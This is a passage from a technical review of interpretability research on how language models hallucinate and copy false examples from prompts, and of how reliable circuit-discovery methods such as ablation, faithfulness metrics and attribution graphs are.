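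These are correlations, and an unusual or difficult question could affect both the probe's reading and the answer. Many answers were also wrong even when the probe indicated the right source. A model can rely on a document and still pick the wrong name from it, so source probes don't detect every kind of hallucination.

Ablation gives some causal evidence that stored knowledge can interfere with a model's use of a document. When Kahardipraja and colleagues ablated parametric heads, Llama became slightly better at giving the answer from documents that contradicted its stored knowledge. The effect was small, which suggests that these heads usually have little influence when a document states the answer plainly.

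How a model resolves the conflict is less clear. According to Boer and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the two kinds of knowledge pass through largely different attention circuits and that both remain present. In this account, the answer depends on which signal becomes stronger across the layers, not on one directly suppressing the other. This differs from the account of GPT-2 small, in which two heads suppress the answer in the prompt. Changing individual heads in Llama 3.1 8B had a weak effect, which fits a more distributed process, but the studies differed in both prompts and models.

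### Copying false examples

A few-shot prompt can also cause false answers when its examples are wrong. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models examples with consistently swapped labels. In one toy task, the prompt labelled "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport", and the model then had to label "beet".

Across 14 text classification tasks, GPT-J's average accuracy was 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with swapped ones. Accuracy measured with the logit lens was similar in both cases up to about layer 13 of 28, then fell when the labels were swapped. Late attention heads caused much of this drop, since removing those after layer 16 raised accuracy with swapped labels to 47.6%, while removing the MLP layers there raised it only to 38.0%.

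To find the heads involved, Halawi and colleagues measured whether each head attended to the labels of examples in the same class as the current input. If $a_{\text{same}}$ is its total attention to those labels, $a_{\text{other}}$ its attention to the labels of other examples, and $k$ the number of possible labels, the score is

$$a_{\text{same}} - \frac{a_{\text{other}}}{k-1}.$$

With three possible labels, a head that gave 60% of its attention to the labels of vegetables and 20% to other labels would score 0.50 for "beet". Ablating the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels, and reduced accuracy only slightly when the labels were correct. The researchers selected the heads using only the toy task, so their effect on the other 14 tasks is good evidence that they have a general role. But when half the examples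 had swapped labels, the ablation closed only about 15% of the gap.

These heads fit the label "induction head" better than the ones Yao and colleagues found with comparatives, because they promote the wrong answer that appears in the prompt. But they do so by matching the class of the input, not by finding an earlier copy of the same token.

Whether the resulting answer counts as a hallucination depends on what the user wants. The model repeats a falsehood if the examples contain mistakes, but the same answer shows successful in-context learning if the user deliberately renamed the categories. A circuit that copies the examples' labels could produce the answer in both cases, and the prompt may not indicate which one applies.

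Components outside attention may also influence whether a model adopts false information from the prompt, since amplifying the H-neurons identified by Gao and colleagues made models slightly more likely to do so.

### Shared components or similar behaviour

The best evidence for shared components comes from ablating heads selected for one behaviour and measuring another. When Kahardipraja and colleagues ablated in-context heads, which process the prompt, performance also fell noticeably on questions without a document. Ablating parametric heads, which recall facts, had little effect on answers from documents. Recall therefore seems to depend on some in-context heads, while reading an answer from a document depends much less on parametric heads.

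The task heads are a likely explanation, because a model has to process the question whichever source it uses. The researchers took these heads' outputs from a question about one person and inserted them after another person's biography, in a prompt with no question. The three models then gave the requested type of information 88% to 95% of the time, compared with 8% to 18% when the outputs came from random heads. This is evidence that the two sources share machinery for representing a request, but it doesn't show that the same machinery is used to learn a new task from examples.

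An individual head in GPT-2 small may also help both to recall stored facts and to use information in the prompt. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found that head L10H0 helps carry a country's name to the end of the prompt when the model recalls its capital. The head is also active in tasks that depend only on the prompt. In the experiments by Ortu and colleagues, it was among the heads that most strongly promoted the false statement. A head that carries forward whatever it attends to could contribute to all of these. But this evidence comes mostly from attention patterns and logit contributions, so ablating L10H0 on each task would strengthen the case.

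Other components do similar jobs without being the same. Function-induction heads and function-vector heads both carry a demonstrated operation to the end of the prompt, yet Ye and colleagues found no overlap between the two sets in Llama 2 7B, where the function-vector heads are all before layer 20 and the function-induction heads are in layers 29 to 31. In Llama 3.2 3B, *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) found that only five of the 20 heads that most control attention to relevant text were also among the 20 that most copy from it.

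Yao and colleagues' ablations show that the heads they found after a demonstration help the model use that demonstration, but they don't show whether these heads also help it recall stored knowledge in the ordinary case. Ablating the same heads on questions the model answers correctly without a demonstration would help settle this.

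## How strong the evidence for these circuits is

Most of the evidence for these circuits comes from changing a model's activations and measuring the effect on its answer. The results depend partly on how researchers make the change, and the model can respond in ways that hide what a component normally does.

### The choice of ablation

Researchers often judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the whole model's performance. To measure this, they ablate everything outside the circuit. They must decide whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what values to replace them with, and whether to do so at every token position. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

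They then varied these choices for a well-known circuit in GPT-2. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its score is

$$\frac{F_{\text{correct}} - F_{\text{incorrect}}}{M_{\text{correct}} - M_{\text{incorrect}}}\times 100\%,$$

where $F$ stands for the logits of the circuit and $M$ for those of the full model. The original score was 87%. With other reasonable methods, the same circuit scored above 100% or below 0%. Cutting edges instead of whole heads raised the score, and using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered it.

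The order of averaging also affects the faithfulness score. Suppose "Mary" leads "John" by 4 logits on one prompt and 0.5 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 1.5 in the circuit. Averaging the leads first, then dividing the circuit's average by the model's, gives 100%, although the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 187.5%. Some published scores are also far from 1, which would be a perfect match. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, for example, reports faithfulness scores of 3.48 and 0.07 for two of its circuits.

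Miller and colleagues argue that each kind of ablation tests a different claim, so researchers should choose the one that tests the claim they are making. Zero ablation removes even what a component contributes on every prompt, which substituting activations from similar prompts would leave largely in place. For the France prompt, zero ablation therefore tests both what the model needs to name any language and what it needs to choose French. Substituting activations from prompts about other countries' languages would isolate the choice of French. Yao and colleagues used zero ablation, so their knowledge circuits probably include parts that have little to do with the individual fact.

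*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how much this can matter for factual questions. Qwen3-0.6B had to pick a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right option's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same on every question. The neurons helped the model answer, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular capital.

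A comparison with random components cannot show this, and it was the only control Yao and colleagues used for the heads that appeared after a demonstration. Their evidence for the mover head in the France circuit is stronger because removing that head shifted probability towards other languages.

### When other components compensate

Removing a component can also change what later components do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model tested on 1,209 factual prompts. When one attention layer's output was replaced with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer sometimes promoted the model's original answer more strongly. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of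 the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for individual heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the right token. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect},$$

where both changes are those caused by the ablation.

Suppose a mover head adds 2.0 to the logit of "French", which leads "Italian" by 1.5. When the head is removed, a later head adds 0.8 more, and an MLP layer that had subtracted 0.9 subtracts only 0.3. The logit of "French" falls by 2.0 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.6, so self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4. If the logit of "Italian" stays the same, "French" still leads by 0.9. Without compensation, "Italian" would have led by 0.5. Someone who looked only at the model's answer could wrongly conclude that the head does nothing.

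Other components taking over a removed head's job explain only part of this self-repair. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, and the final normalisation step then scales up what remains, including other support for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this scaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Self-repair also varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

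They reply that compensation is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest. An ablation may underestimate an important head, but the head will usually still stand out. This is a good defence of searches for the main parts of a circuit, but it gives less support to claims that a component is unimportant, such as the finding that larger models lose little few-shot accuracy without their induction heads, even in ablation with exclusion. Rushing and Nanda report that models don't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads, which supports that finding, but they call this evidence anecdotal.

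One check is to hold later components at their original values during the ablation. This prevents compensation, but it also hides the head's effects through those components, so researchers need results both with and without holding them fixed.

Compensation can also distort the results of a search that deletes edges one at a time, as Yao and colleagues' method does. If two heads can do the same job, the search may delete the one the model normally uses because the other takes over. The search must then keep the second head, so the resulting circuit still recalls the fact but relies on a head that the intact model may hardly use.

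### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even without compensation, a search may find many equally good circuits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a network small enough to check every possible circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There were 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly on their own. Each could be interpreted as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. Larger networks had more possible explanations, while networks trained on several functions at once had fewer.

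Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2, even though language models learn far more tasks than the networks above and so might have fewer alternatives for each. They searched for one circuit that completes sentences like the one about John and Mary, then for a second, with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, yet both chose the right name every time.

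Chen and colleagues infer that a model normally has many mechanisms for the same task. The experiment shows more clearly that accuracy and small size are not enough to identify a unique circuit. The search trains its choice of edges to produce the right name, so it could assemble a working route that the intact model does not use. When the researchers removed the first circuit, the rest of the model still contained 93% of the second circuit's edges but chose correctly only 46% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Either the 96 edges that the circuits share matter a great deal, or the other edges left in the model interfere with the second circuit.

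Two circuits can also have different edges and still work the same way. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for literal copying from five Pythia models, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits had different edges, even when the researchers repeated the search with tokens of similar frequency. But circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

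The researchers also checked that their tests could detect two mechanisms when two existed. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when they saw one cue and to answer from memory when they saw another. The tests correctly found two mechanisms in the six models where direct ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components.

Their result depended on keeping only the edges the search selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of each selected component, which raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Given these findings, it is sensible to repeat the search and trust the edges that recur in most runs.

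Changing the form of the task can make more difference than changing the tokens. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted circuits for pairs of variants of the same task. Each circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. A circuit for the France prompt may therefore not explain how the same model answers "Which language do people speak in France?"

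The opposite problem is a circuit that appears in every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP layers, mostly the same components recurred across examples of a task. But with one discovery method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

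Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. For the same task, the two discovery methods found circuits that shared only 23% of their combined heads and MLP layers. Circuits that the first method found for two different tasks shared more, 56%. This is another reason to compare a knowledge circuit with one for a different relation, as well as with random edges.

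Another experiment by Yavuz suggests that errors may be especially hard to trace to one cause. The models had to answer questions such as "Who is the uncle of the main character of *The Lion King*?", where the answer is Scar and the intermediate step is Simba. Inserting the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the main character made three small models prefer the intermediate step in 28 of 32 cases. Often a few of the 12 neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, either of two non-overlapping sets of neurons could change the answer on its own.

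These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer had led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it had led by more. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, many small changes could correct a narrow error, such as "Malaysian" only just beating "Ringgit", and a successful correction would be weak evidence of what caused the error.

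Formal tests have not settled which published circuits to trust. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three requirements into statistical tests: a circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, account for where that behaviour happens, and contain no unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six circuits. Those built into a model by hand fitted these requirements, while circuits discovered in trained transformers did so "to varying degrees".

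Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful without being unique. If the aim is to predict or reduce hallucination, any circuit that reliably does so is good enough. Uniqueness matters more for the claim that a particular head *caused* an error, because a different circuit might explain the same error through other components.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs describe features on a single prompt, so they can be more specific than circuits of heads and layers. But they gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The researchers chose their published examples from that quarter, and they describe them as existence proofs and a biased sample. The default-refusal circuit is therefore evidence that this mechanism can operate in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it doesn't establish that the mechanism explains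 most of the model's hallucinations.

The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend where they do. The replacement model copies the original model's attention patterns and treats them as fixed. A graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan can show that information from his name reached the end of the prompt, but not why a head attended to the name. This is a serious gap for theories of hallucination, because Ferrando and colleagues found that signals of familiarity change how much attention a name receives. The graphs also leave part of in-context learning unexplained, because heads have to find the relevant examples.

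Another gap is that a graph omits any feature that others have fully suppressed, because its nodes are active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku is thought to name Jordan's sport because its "can't answer" features are suppressed, yet these features may not appear in the graph at all. Finding them requires the prompt about the unknown Michael Batkin, where they are active. Each graph also has "error nodes", which represent whatever the replacement model failed to reproduce and have no interpretation.

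Researchers can test a graph by intervening on the original model, but some of the agreement between the two is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features before that layer must match the graph. Effects on later features can differ, and some indirect connections in a graph may not exist in the original model. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's output.

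In one of its best examples, the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph has an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This change is specific and easy to predict from the graph, whereas a large disturbance could turn an answer into a refusal in several ways.

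### Larger models, longer answers and agents

Most of the circuit evidence on hallucination and in-context learning comes from open models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from 2024. Larger models sometimes work differently. In Yin and Steinhardt's experiments, for example, the gap between the two kinds of head widened with model size. The same components may therefore not do the same jobs in current frontier models.

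Most experiments also measure one short answer, often a single token. In longer answers, the cause of a word may come much earlier. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet with the word "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Steering these features changed the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the "rabbit" couplet, a circuit traced only at the position just before the last word would have missed the activity at the line break. A false date in a biography could also depend on a choice the model made several words earlier.

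Agents pose further problems, because each action changes the text they see next. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied an agent that used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to navigate live websites. The prompt listed the available actions at each step, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions the agent took were not on the list. These actions are hallucinations in the sense that they depart from the information in the prompt. For example, when asked to find a car on a dealer's site, the agent tried to type in a search box that was not among its options.

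A linear probe at the end of the prompt predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80, before the agent had written anything. Steering with a probe direction from the point where the agent begins to name a page element corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, steering would reduce invented actions from 326 to about 96 in every 1,000, counting the valid actions it spoiled. This does not mean that the agent completed more tasks, because an action on the list can still be the wrong one for the task. Steering lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the list's text format, so the direction seems to depend partly on how the prompt presents the actions.

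Finding a circuit was much harder. The best combination of changes to attention heads and MLP layers corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. Amplifying one MLP layer tenfold could make the agent produce an invalid action, but the action was a meaningless string of characters, unlike the plausible search boxes the agent normally invented. A component that produces an error when amplified may therefore not cause the errors the model normally makes.

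Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one controlled way, and these were hard to construct. Aghzal and colleagues removed the agent's chosen action from the list, but the agent then invented an action only 38% of the time. Corrupting the list with noise also had little effect when the agent had used the same page element before, because it could recover the name from its own history. The agent did not always rely on the same part of the prompt, which may partly explain why no small set of components stood out.

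The study covers one older model with 7 billion parameters and one type of error, so a better method might still find a circuit. Aghzal and colleagues point to work by Pan and colleagues (2026) on tracing answers that span many tokens, and by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2026) on where to intervene in behaviours that many components share. Aghzal and colleagues found that a team can predict and reduce a hallucination without being able to explain it.

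AI agents may make it practical to analyse more circuits. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave agents 84 small transformers with known circuits and had them run their own experiments to work out what each component did. The best agent assigned the correct role, out of five, to 79% of the 163 components. Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44%. The agents usually formed sensible hypotheses but were less reliable at testing them. They also started with the correct circuit, which researchers studying a real hallucination would not have.

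### What a convincing explanation would have to show

A convincing circuit explanation of a hallucination would meet the following conditions:

- **A real error.** The complete answer is false or unsupported, not just its first token. If the explanation is failed recall, independent questions show that the model has stored the right fact.
- **A difference from correct answers.** The proposed components behave differently when the model answers closely matched questions correctly, including rewordings of the same question.
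- **A specific repair.** Changing those components by a realistic amount produces the right answer. The same change elsewhere in the model does not, and the repair leaves other correct answers intact.
- **The natural error in reverse.** Disturbing the same components on a question the model gets right produces the kind of false answer the model gives by itself.
- **A suitable ablation.** Claims about a particular fact use activations from comparable prompts, and the results include the spread across prompts as well as the average.
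- **Allowance for hidden effects.** The experiments measure compensation by later components, and test components separately in case their effects cancel out.
- **Comparison with rival circuits.** Repeated searches and a second discovery method find the same essential parts, and a circuit for another relation works less well.
- **Success on new cases.** The explanation predicts which unseen questions the model will get wrong, and does so better than simple signs such as the model's confidence or the popularity of the subject.
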